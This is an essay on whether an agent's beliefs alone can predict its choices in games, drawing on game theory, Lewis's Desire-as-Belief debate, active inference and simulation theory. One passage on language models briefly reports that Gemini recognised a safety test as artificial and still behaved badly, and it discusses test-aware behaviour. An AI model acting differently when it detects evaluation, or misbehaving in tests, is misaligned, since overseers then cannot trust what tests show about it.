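# Can an agent's beliefs alone predict its choices in games, or must its desires be modelled?

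## Beliefs, desires and choices in a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Examples include chess, auctions, price wars and two people trying to get past each other in a corridor. An agent in a game usually does better if it can predict what the others will do. Psychologists study this ability as *theory of mind*, which *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) defines as the capacity to explain, predict and justify the behaviour of others by ascribing goals, intentions, beliefs or desires to them. Economists and philosophers approach prediction through *epistemic game theory*, the study of how players' rationality and beliefs about each other affect their choices.

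Both literatures have to settle how much a predictor must know about its target, the agent whose choices it wants to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and desires together completely determine its choices, though some dispute this. Whether a predictor could use the beliefs alone is a separate question, and stating it properly requires some further concepts.

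Predicting a player differs from predicting a rockfall, because the player may also be trying to predict you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a fugitive who can cross a river by a safe bridge, a bridge under a crumbling cliff or a bridge full of cobras. If he is alone, he only needs to know how dangerous each bridge is. If an armed pursuer on the far bank must pick one bridge to watch, he also has to consider which one she will pick. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can work that out too, and any reason he finds for choosing a bridge is also a reason for her to watch it.

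### Games, beliefs and utilities

The simplest formal description of a game, the *strategic form*, has three parts: a list of players, a set of acts for each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of acts. Players choose without knowing what the others have chosen, though not necessarily at the same moment. Two firms that secretly decide on their marketing plans months apart are still playing a simultaneous game.

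With two players the whole description fits in a table, the *payoff matrix*. The standard example here is the Stag Hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, while a hare runs past that any of them could catch alone. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, use these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
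|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's. If both players hunt stag, they get 3 each. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare always gets something, and gets slightly more when the other hunts stag, because then nobody competes for the hares.

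In this literature, a *belief* is a probability from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly an agent holds something to be true. It can differ from the real chances. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but Mary thinks it is fair. Her probability for heads is 0.5, and anyone predicting how she will bet needs that number rather than the true 30%. Game theorists call a belief about what another player will do a *conjecture*.

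*Utility* is a number for how much an agent desires an outcome. It need not match money or happiness, since a person may want an outcome because it is fair and be no happier for it. The procedure for assigning these numbers goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the person finds the two equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 0.75. We can choose any zero and unit for the scale (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4), so the two 3s in the top left cell of the Stag Hunt do not mean that both hunters want the stag equally badly.

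Payoff numbers can be read as measuring desires, which are mental states that help to cause choices, or as only summarising a consistent pattern of choices, which economists call revealed preference. Larrouy and Lecouteux adopt the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection to revealed preference. If the payoffs already record what the player would choose, they include the influence of belief, so belief has no separate role in explaining the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists prefer to read the numbers as desires, though revealed preference still has defenders. That reading is the relevant one here, because asking whether beliefs suffice without desires only makes sense if the two are separate things.

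### From belief and payoff to choice

Beliefs and utilities combine in *expected utility*, the average of the utilities an act might bring, each weighted by its probability. A picnic has high expected utility for someone who hates getting wet and thinks rain unlikely, and a lower one as rain comes to seem more likely. In a game, the uncertain thing is the other player's act. If *p*(*b*) is the probability a player gives to the other's act *b*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the player's own utility when it does *a* and the other does *b*, then

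EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over every act *b* open to the other.

An act is a *best response* to a conjecture if no other act has a higher expected utility given that conjecture. A player is *indifferent* between acts that have the same expected utility.

Take a hunter who gives probability *p* to the other hunting stag. Her expected utilities are

- stag: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
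- hare: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Stag is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. At one half, both acts are worth 1.5 and she is indifferent. A hunter with *p* = 0.6 should hunt stag (1.8 against 1.6), and a hunter with *p* = 0.4 should hunt hare (1.2 against 1.4). These two hunters want the same things to the same degree and differ only in what they expect.

Changing the payoffs can also change what a player should choose. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses different payoffs: a shared stag is worth 4, a stag hunted alone 0, and a hare 3 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag is now worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare 3, so the threshold rises to three quarters. The hunter with *p* = 0.6 should now hunt hare (2.4 against 3), although her belief has not changed.

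In general, a player gains some amount *G* by hunting stag instead of hare when the other hunts stag, and loses some amount *L* by doing so when the other hunts hare. Stag is the better act when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the first matrix *G* and *L* are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. With Skyrms's numbers *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, so it is 3/4. The payoffs alone fix the threshold, her belief is *p*, and her choice depends on whether *p* exceeds the threshold.

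A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium where both hunt stag (against a stag hunter, 3 beats 2) and another where both hunt hare (against a hare hunter, 1 beats 0). So someone who knows the payoff matrix and knows that both hunters are rational still cannot say which animal they will hunt. Larrouy and Lecouteux complain that this makes classical game theory of little help to a player. Rational hunters also may not reach an equilibrium. Suppose the first is sure the second will hunt stag, and the second is sure the first will hunt hare. Each chooses the best response to a mistaken belief, so the first hunts stag and gets 0, while the second hunts hare and gets 2.

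Some games have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks an act. In matching pennies two players each show a coin, and the row player wins if the faces match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whatever pair of faces comes up, the loser would have done better to show the other side, so the game has an equilibrium only if we allow *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over a player's acts. Theorists disagree about whether these describe deliberate randomising or other people's uncertainty about the player. If the column player shows heads with probability *q*, heads is worth 2*q* − 1 to the row player and tails is worth 1 − 2*q*. These are equal only at *q* = 1/2, where both are 0. The same calculation applies to the column player with the signs reversed. In equilibrium, therefore, each player shows heads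 with probability 1/2 and is indifferent between heads and tails. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Two senses of "beliefs alone"

"Predicting an agent from beliefs alone" can refer to the agent's beliefs or to the predictor's. The two are easy to confuse because the same number can appear in both. Suppose Ann and Bob are about to hunt, and Ann wants to predict what Bob will do. The number 0.7 could be Bob's probability that Ann will hunt stag, or Ann's probability that Bob will.

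If the belief is Bob's, Ann knows something about what Bob believes. She may also know more, such as what Bob thinks she expects of him. In the first sense of "beliefs alone", she must predict Bob's act from his beliefs, with no information about what he wants. A belief of 0.7 is above the threshold of one half in the first matrix but below Skyrms's threshold of three quarters, and Ann does not know which payoffs, if either, are Bob's.

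In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) formally define a game to include every player's utility function, so their analyst knows the players' desires before eliciting their beliefs. They write that once the analyst has elicited a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs (her conjecture, her beliefs about the others' conjectures, and so on), "we know her best replies". Read without the definition, this remark could be mistaken for a claim that beliefs are enough.

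The second sense is the predictor's own probabilities about the target's acts. If the 0.7 is Ann's, it is already a prediction. Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that, in a game played once, a player needs only her probabilities for an opponent's acts, because she can average over everything else she thinks about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes them alongside Robert Stalnaker, who treats other agents' acts like chance events and natural disasters. For Stalnaker, other agents' utilities matter to a player only as information that helps her predict their acts.

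Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that Bob has the payoffs of the first matrix, in which case she gives him a 0.9 chance of hunting stag, and 20% likely that he has Skyrms's payoffs, in which case she gives him a 0.1 chance. The weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, is her overall probability that he will hunt stag. To choose her own act, she needs only that probability and her own payoffs. She should hunt stag if her payoffs are those of the first matrix, and hare, narrowly, if they are Skyrms's. Ann used Bob's possible desires to calculate the 0.74, but she might have reached much the same figure from how often he hunted stag last month.

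Kadane and Larkey thought economists should look to other disciplines, including cognitive psychology, to learn where these probabilities should come from. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux, John Harsanyi objected that players expect each other to act rationally, and that game theorists should work out how to choose the probabilities rationally.

So there are two questions to keep apart:

- Given the target's beliefs, and no information about its desires, does anything follow about its act?
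- Can a predictor reach good probabilities for the target's acts without attributing any desires to it?

A "no" to the first does not commit anyone to a "no" to the second.

### Four methods of prediction

The methods differ in what the predictor works from, and so in what it would take for each to succeed.

| Method | What the predictor works from | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Target's beliefs only | The target's conjecture and its other beliefs | The beliefs single out an act, or at least exclude some, whatever the target wants |
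| Belief–desire model | Beliefs and utilities attributed to the target | The best response the predictor works out is the act the target takes |
| Simulation | The target's supposed mental states, put through the predictor's own decision process | The predictor's process arrives at the act the target takes |
| Behaviour forecast | Past conduct or a prior, with no goals attributed | Acts turn up about as often as the forecast probabilities imply |

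The belief–desire model is the method closest to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Its supporters hope that it will carry over to situations nobody has yet observed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe the hope that if an AI system behaves as if it has a certain goal or belief, people can make reasonable predictions about it even where they cannot test it thoroughly. A demanding test would therefore change the game. The predictor would watch Bob hunt under the first matrix and then predict what he will do once a hare is worth 3 to him.

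The behaviour forecast closely resembles "policy reconstruction", a method in computer science in which a model predicts the probabilities of another agent's actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the methods artificial agents use to predict one another, lists it.

Simulation is different from running the target's own program. In simulation, the predictor uses its own decision process and relies on that process being similar to the target's. When the target is a computer program, the predictor may instead be able to run that program on the same input and read off the answer, which uses the target's own decision process.

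A prediction can also be either a single act or a probability for each act, and the two must be checked differently. In matching pennies, a 50/50 forecast may be exactly right about a player who tosses her coin, even though it doesn't specify which face she will show. Checking it takes many rounds. Heads should come up about half the time, and nothing the predictor could have known before each round, such as the face she showed last, should have made a better forecast possible.

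## The argument that beliefs alone settle nothing, and attempts to do without desires

Two women each play a coin game against the same man. Both believe he will show heads with probability 0.7, but one wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose each woman gets a utility of 1 from the result she wants and −1 from the other. For the woman who wants a match, showing heads has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and showing tails has −0.4, so she shows heads. For the other woman, heads has −0.4 and tails has 0.4, so she shows tails. Someone who knew only their beliefs about the man's coin could not have predicted that they would choose differently.

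The women in this example share the relevant beliefs and differ in what they want. The example leaves out money because, if they were playing for pennies, both might want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs about which result pays.

### The argument in four steps

The example generalises:

1. A rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs.
2. An agent's beliefs do not fix its utilities. Whatever it believes, it could want anything.
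3. For any belief and any available act, some utility function makes that act the best one.
4. So for any belief and any act, there could be a rational agent who has that belief and chooses that act. Beliefs alone exclude no act.

Premise 3 has a short proof. For any act *a*\*, an agent could assign utility 1 to every combination of acts that includes *a*\* and utility 0 to every other combination. The expected utility of *a*\* would then be 1 and that of every other act would be 0, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the other players' acts.

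This may look like a cheat, since the agent described values doing *a*\* for its own sake. Suppose instead that agents care only about whether the faces match, and that they have a third option of tossing the coin instead of placing it. With a belief of 0.7 in heads, showing heads produces a match with probability 0.7, showing tails with probability 0.3, and tossing with probability 0.5. Tossing is halfway between the other two, so it can never be the single best act, and it ties for best only if the agent is indifferent to matching. The belief therefore comes close to excluding tossing, but only if we also know that the agent cares about nothing except matching, which is information about its desires.

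Beliefs can still be very useful to a predictor. Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that Bob is a matcher and 20% likely that he is a mismatcher. If she learns that he gives heads a probability of 70%, she should be 80% confident that he will show heads. If she learns that he gives heads a probability of 30%, she should be 80% confident that he will show tails. She needs his belief to work out which act is 80% likely, but the 80% comes from her opinion about what he wants.

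### Hume, Davidson and the two kinds of attitude

Premise 2 goes back to David Hume, who wrote in the 1730s that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999), the philosopher David Lewis read this as saying that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. He took "passions" to cover every desire, including calm ones, and "reason" to be the faculty that regulates belief. Lewis also stated premise 2 as "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief.

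Hume thought that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reject the most influential modern version of this claim. They describe the story by Elizabeth Anscombe that usually accompanies it. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match what is in his basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they ought to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

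In 1963 Donald Davidson based an account of action on the same division. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* states the theory that descends from it, which is that a person can be motivated to do something only by a desire for some result together with a belief that doing it will secure that result. The common-sense objection is that people often do what they don't want to do, such as getting out of bed or keeping a burdensome promise. Humeans reply by using "desire" very broadly. Davidson's term was *pro-attitude*, which covers approval and the judgement that an act would be dutiful, as well as liking and wanting.

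In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis defends the broad use of "desire" with an example about hiring. Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, who is your old friend and good company, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane. An opponent of Hume would say that your belief about what is good overcame your desire. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that your wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one. Anyone predicting your vote would therefore need to know more than what you enjoy.

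The Humean account is a theory of what moves people to act, whereas the four-step argument is about what a predictor can infer from partial information. Both rely on premise 2, so if some beliefs fixed what a rational agent wants, the account would be hard to defend and step 4 would no longer follow. That is why most attempts to do without desires are attacks on premise 2.

### When the payoffs seem to be known already

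The least philosophical objection is that nobody predicts a player in total ignorance of what she wants. People who play for money nearly always prefer more of it, and that can be enough to exclude an act whatever the player believes. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these prizes in dollars:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

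Defecting earns 4 dollars instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. It therefore *dominates* cooperating, because it earns more whatever the other player does. A predictor who knows that the row player wants as many dollars as possible can rule out cooperation without knowing what she expects the other player to do.

But this prediction uses a desire and no belief about the other player, so it is no evidence that beliefs can predict choices without desires. A different desire reverses the prediction, even when the prizes stay the same. Suppose the row player cares about the other player's dollars exactly as much as her own, and so wants the largest total. Against a cooperator, cooperating now gives 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 4, so cooperating dominates.

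The assumption that players prefer more money to less is also too weak to predict their choices in most games, even for a predictor who knows their beliefs exactly. If the Stag Hunt payoffs in the previous section (3 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 2 or 1 for a hare) are in dollars, a hunter whose utility is proportional to her dollars has the same 50% threshold as before. A risk-averse hunter whose utility is the square root of her dollars gains √3 − √2, about 0.32, by choosing stag when her partner does, and loses 1 by choosing it when her partner hunts hare, so her threshold is 1/1.32, or about 76%. Both hunters prefer more money to less, but if each believes her partner is 60% likely to hunt stag, the first hunts stag and the second hunts hare.

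In practice, the objection is often right. In an auction or a chess game, a rough assumption about desires is usually safe, and most of a predictor's remaining uncertainty will be about what the players believe. She can then put all her effort into modelling beliefs, though her predictions still depend on the assumption about desires.

### Desire as a belief about what is good

A more ambitious objection is that desires are a kind of belief, or at least that a rational agent's desires always match some of its beliefs. If wanting Neiss to get the job goes with believing that this outcome would be good, then a full list of someone's beliefs would already contain their desires, and premise 2 would be false.

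Lewis gave this idea a precise form in order to attack it. Let *C* be a rational agent's credences and *V* the values it gives to propositions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any proposition *A*, let *A*° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that *A* would be good. The Desire as Belief thesis is that, for every *A*,

*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*°).

Someone who is 80% confident that hiring Neiss would be good thus wants Neiss hired to degree 0.8. Lewis thought this conflicts with *conditionalising*, the standard way of revising beliefs. An agent who conditionalises after learning *E* sets their new credence in any proposition *X* to their old credence in *X* given *E*, written *C*(*X* | *E*). Bradley and List (2009) give a short version of his argument in *Desire-as-belief revisited*.

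1. Suppose that the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Suppose also that learning that *A* is true does not change how much the agent values *A*. Bradley and List call this *invariance*.
3. After the agent learns *A*, the value of *A* is *C*(*A*° | *A*), by the thesis. Before, it was *C*(*A*°). By invariance these are equal, so *C*(*A*° | *A*) = *C*(*A*°). In other words, whether *A* is true has no bearing, for this agent, on whether *A* would be good.
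4. Conditionalising can destroy that equality, even if it held at the start.

A numerical example illustrates the last step. Let *A* be "Neiss is hired", so that *A*° is "it would be good if Neiss were hired". The agent gives each a credence of 1/2 and regards them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a credence of 1/4. A reliable colleague now tells her that at least one of the two is true. That rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. *A*° is true in two of these three, so her credence in it rises to 2/3. But *A*° is true in only one of the two combinations in which Neiss is hired, so *C*(*A*° | *A*) is still 1/2. By the thesis, she should want Neiss hired to degree 2/3 now, and to degree 1/2 once she hears that he has been, which violates invariance.

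Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis rather than conditionalising. Weakening the thesis would not help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the two sides of the equation can differ so much that even "nearly equal" or "proportional" would be false.

#### The replies and what they cost

Huw Price had a reply ready within a year, in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). He replaced the agent's credence that *A* would be good with its credence that *A* would be good *given that A is true*:

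*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*° | *A*).

In the hiring example this is 1/2 before and after the colleague speaks, and still 1/2 once Neiss is hired, so the conflict disappears. The drawback is that a desire no longer corresponds to any plain belief about what is good. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) reconstructs a further complaint of Lewis's. Lewis thought that Price's formula could be rewritten as *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then be pursuing the same thing, and any two with the same beliefs would have the same desires. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". Campbell thinks that Price could resist the rewriting.

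Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of *A*° change with the agent's state of mind, whereas Lewis's proof holds it fixed while the credences change. If "*A* is good" means something like "I approve of *A*", it can express a different proposition after the agent changes her mind, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis had foreseen this response and thought it too easy, since for almost any pattern of desires one could find some propositions with the right credences. Reading "good" this way also raises a familiar problem in ethics. If you call a plan good and I call it bad, we are each reporting an attitude and, strictly speaking, not contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds could still treat such a difference as a sign that someone has made a mistake.

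Bradley and List instead restrict what facts can show about values. They treat a possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two to get the probability of the world. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes a purely evaluative belief, so the equality in step 3 still holds. The colleague's message mixes fact and value, so it is not the kind of learning the model permits. The restriction is quite severe, because finding out that everyone who took a certain job came to regret it could not change anyone's purely evaluative beliefs. Bradley and List do not claim that the separation always holds. Where facts and values are correlated, they would give up invariance, because it is then unsurprising that learning *A* changes one's opinion of *A*.

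That second option has independent support. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) argue that invariance was already false in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, a proposition's value is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be, and news one already has is worth nothing. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be excited to hear that she will. They conclude that Lewis's proof fails, but they still think the simple thesis is false. If two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat, you may be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis puts the value of saving her close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as valuable, which would put its value close to 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1.

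The obvious repair is to allow degrees of goodness, so that the strength of an agent's desire for a thing matches how much good the agent *expects* from it. Broome (1991) proposed this version in *Desire, belief and expectation* and thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015) then showed in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that this thesis, too, can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson keep the thesis consistent by letting the content of propositions about value vary, an approach close to Hájek and Pettit's.

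#### Would the thesis help a predictor?

Suppose that one of these versions is true. On Campbell's reading of Lewis, the function that takes *A* to *A*° can differ from one rational agent to another. For one agent, *A*° might be the proposition that *A* makes people happier, and for another, that *A* honours a tradition. They could agree about the probability of every proposition and still want different things, because different propositions set the strength of their desires. A predictor with a complete list of the target's credences would still have to find out which of those propositions set the strength of the target's desires, which means learning what the target cares about.

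Only the strong version, with one objective good *G* for everybody, would let the predictor infer an agent's desires from its beliefs alone. On that version, if the matcher and the mismatcher were both rational, they would have to disagree about something, perhaps about whether matching is good. This would refute premise 2, but the strong version is a demanding theory of value, and few people would want to base a forecast of a coin game on it. The predictor would also still need to know the target's beliefs about goodness, which do not seem any easier to discover than its desires.

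### Preferences written as expectations

The philosophers above mostly ask whether rational desires must match beliefs about what is good. Some theories in neuroscience go further and explain action without appealing to what is good. According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in those predictions, either by revising them or by moving the body so that they come true. The second process is called *active inference*, a name sometimes also used for the whole framework, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed.

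On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and therefore expects itself to press. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". That construct is a prediction weighted by its *precision*. Contrary evidence does little to change a high-precision prediction, so the agent can remove the error only by acting to make the prediction true.

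Critics usually start with the *dark room problem*. A creature that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room, predict darkness, and always be right. Defenders answer that animals have stubborn, optimistic expectations, such as having a full stomach. As the creature gets hungrier, this expectation becomes increasingly wrong, and the creature has to go out and eat to correct the error.

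Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, doubt that one state can be both a belief and a desire. Someone reaching for a mug has to register where her hand is now and also aim at where it should be. If her only representation is the prediction "my hand is on the mug", she has to ignore contrary evidence until the movement is over. Yet people nudged mid-reach correct the movement as it happens. Giving a prediction more weight means giving the evidence against it less, so a prediction acting as a desire cannot also be a belief that responds to evidence. Yon and colleagues also mention drug users who expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

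The philosopher Colin Klein has a related objection about changing one's mind. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must resist evidence, or the agent would learn from a long thirsty afternoon that it does not drink when thirsty. But when the agent finds out that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change immediately. One could add an exception to the prediction, but almost every circumstance would need its own. A Humean can say that the agent no longer wants this water, without changing its other beliefs.

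#### Expected free energy in a game

Newer models in this family let an agent compare plans. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this change reintroduced desires. The agent gives each plan a score, its *expected free energy*, and favours plans with low scores. One part of the score measures uncertainty, and another measures how far the plan's likely outcomes are from those the agent prefers.

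Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, apply the method to repeated games such as the Stag Hunt. Their agents observe one another's acts without error, which simplifies the formula. Leaving aside a term for learning about how the game develops, the expected free energy of an act *u* is

*G*(*u*) = − Σ *q*(*o* | *u*) · log *p*\*(*o*) − *H*(*u*).

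Here *o* is an outcome, meaning a combination of everyone's acts, and *q*(*o* | *u*) is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it does *u*. *H*(*u*) measures how uncertain the agent is about what it will observe, and so how much it could learn. The preferences are in *p*\*, which has the form of a probability distribution over outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate it from the agent's payoffs *g*:

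*p*\*(*o*) = exp *g*(*o*) / Σ exp *g*(*o*′), summed over every outcome *o*′.

The logarithm undoes the exponential, so log *p*\*(*o*) is the payoff *g*(*o*) minus a constant. The first term of *G* is therefore minus the expected payoff, plus a constant that is the same for every act. If two acts offer equal chances to learn, the one with lower expected free energy has higher expected utility.

Their Stag Hunt pays 4 for a shared stag, 1 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 when both hunt hare. The formula turns these payoffs into "probabilities" of about 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose an agent thinks the other player is 60% likely to hunt stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, against 2.6 for hare, and the first term of the free energy favours stag by the same 0.2. The agent believes the other will hunt stag with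 probability 0.6, but in *p*\* the two outcomes in which the other does so add up to 0.88. The agent would be contradicting itself if *p*\* were a second forecast, but the numbers are consistent if *p*\* represents what it wants.

One of their simulations comes close to being a test of the underdetermination argument. Two agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, a game in which it pays to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate with a defector. They settled into a pattern where one mostly defected and the other mostly cooperated. Over ten rounds the experimenters then changed the payoffs to those of the Stag Hunt, where it pays to do whatever the other does. The agents swapped roles. The defector had learned to expect cooperation, and under the new payoffs the best reply to that was to cooperate, while the cooperator had learned to expect defection and began to defect. What the agents had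 learned about each other carried over from one game to the next, and the change in *p*\* reversed what they did about it. (In the run that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe in detail, both ended up mostly cooperating.)

These agents are never told each other's payoffs. Each one predicts the others only by estimating how likely they are to cooperate, so it needs preferences only for its own choice. To predict what the agents would do after the payoffs changed, an outside observer would have needed to know *p*\*.

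#### Removed or renamed?

Defenders of the framework have said explicitly that it replaces value with belief. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that what matters is how the agent uses it. The standard models store the agent's information about how the world works in one set of tables and its preferred outcomes in another. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a place where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Such an agent has both beliefs and desires, even if its designers call both "beliefs".

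Their argument depends on the two tables being updated differently, which does not happen in some models. In simulations by Sajid and others, an agent learns to prefer what it has observed most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, notices this, and comes to prefer spaghetti for life. Because this agent's desires are just its expectations, a predictor who knew how it learned and what it had seen could work out what it would pursue without modelling its desires separately. Few animals or people seem to be like this, since someone can decide that she dislikes a dish after one bite.

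Which side is right about the word "desire" makes little difference to predicting behaviour. Suppose two creatures both give a probability of 0.9 to eating tomorrow. When no food appears, one lowers its estimate and the other goes hunting. The 0.9 doesn't show which creature will keep its expectation and act to make it true, so a predictor has to know that as well. Clark would describe this further fact as the precision of a prediction, and a Humean would describe it as the second creature's desire to eat.

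### Acting by fulfilling one's own predictions

Some AI researchers now describe large language models in similar terms. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, and when people connect it to tools, the tools carry out its predictions about what "the assistant" does next. On this view, the system has no utility function, and its outputs are predictions about whichever world best fits the context. An action is a prediction that becomes more likely to be true because the system makes it, such as "I pick up the glass". A goal is a predicted outcome that depends on the system's actions, such as "I will have had a drink". "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the system does.

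Supporters of the view cite cases in which Google's Gemini recognised a safety test as artificial and still behaved badly. They argue that a system with a fixed aim of impressing its examiners should have behaved well, whereas one that continues a story in the most plausible way might well act out the misdeed the story was written to invite. This is weak evidence against desires, because an agent that wanted to do whatever the exercise seemed to call for would behave the same way.

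A better test is what the theory would let someone predict. Suppose the player in the coin game is a self-predicting system that gives probability *r* to showing heads. Let *f*(*r*) be the actual chance that it shows heads when it makes that prediction. The prediction is accurate when *f*(*r*) = *r*. But if the system chooses its move by drawing from its own predicted probabilities, as language models commonly do with words, then *f*(*r*) = *r* for every *r* from 0 to 1. Every prediction it could make would be accurate, so a drive to predict accurately gives it no reason to show one face rather than the other.

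An outsider who can read *r* just before the move has an excellent forecast, and she needs no utilities to get it. This is a real exception to step 4 of the argument. It arises because the system does not choose by maximising expected utility, as premise 1 requires, and because the belief in question is about its own act. Something similar is true of people. If Bob sincerely believes that he is about to show heads, he probably will. For an ordinary agent, though, such a belief usually reports a decision already made, so learning it is more like overhearing the choice than predicting it. For a language model, reading *r* means running the program up to the point of choice. The conclusion in step 4 is therefore safest when restricted to beliefs about matters other than the agent's own conduct and wishes. (Bayesian players who predict their own acts along with everybody else's raise further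 problems, which belong with the theorems on learning.)

If the outsider cannot read *r*, she has to know where it comes from. In a language model, it would depend on the text so far, the expectations the model learned in training about characters like the one it is playing, and which of those expectations take priority when they conflict. None of these is a utility function, and for a model that mostly continues familiar patterns, a good record of what it did in similar contexts might be all she needs.

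The self-prediction view has difficulty with agents that pursue something they think unlikely. A child who will one day win an Olympic medal does not start out expecting to win one, so by the definition above the medal is not yet her goal. Supporters of the view admit this and suggest adding a lasting bias towards one belief ("I will win a medal"), so strong that her other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit it. But a state that stays fixed while the agent changes the world to match it has the same direction of fit as the shopper's list.

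Suppose two self-predicting players both expect the man to show heads with probability 0.7. One has a fixed expectation that the faces will match, and the other that they will differ. The first shows heads and the second shows tails. If the man starts to favour tails and both players notice, both switch. These are the choices the matcher and the mismatcher would make. To predict them, an observer has to find out which expectation each player holds fixed.

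## Predicting others by simulating them

A matcher can easily predict another matcher who thinks heads 70% likely. She can ask what she would do herself with that belief, and predict that the other player will do the same. She needs no theory of how beliefs and desires produce choices, and she may never consider what the other player wants. If people usually predict each other this way, perhaps they don't need to model desires.

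From the 1960s, most philosophers and psychologists assumed that people predict one another by applying a body of general knowledge, much of which they could not put into words. Philosophers called this knowledge folk psychology, and its core principle is that beliefs and desires cause actions. The view that we rely on it is called *theory-theory*. In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed a rival, *simulation theory*, which holds that we use our own minds as models of other people's. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) writes that efficiency was one of the original motives. A brain that can already make decisions has little need to store a theory of decision-making if it can use itself as a stand-in for other brains.

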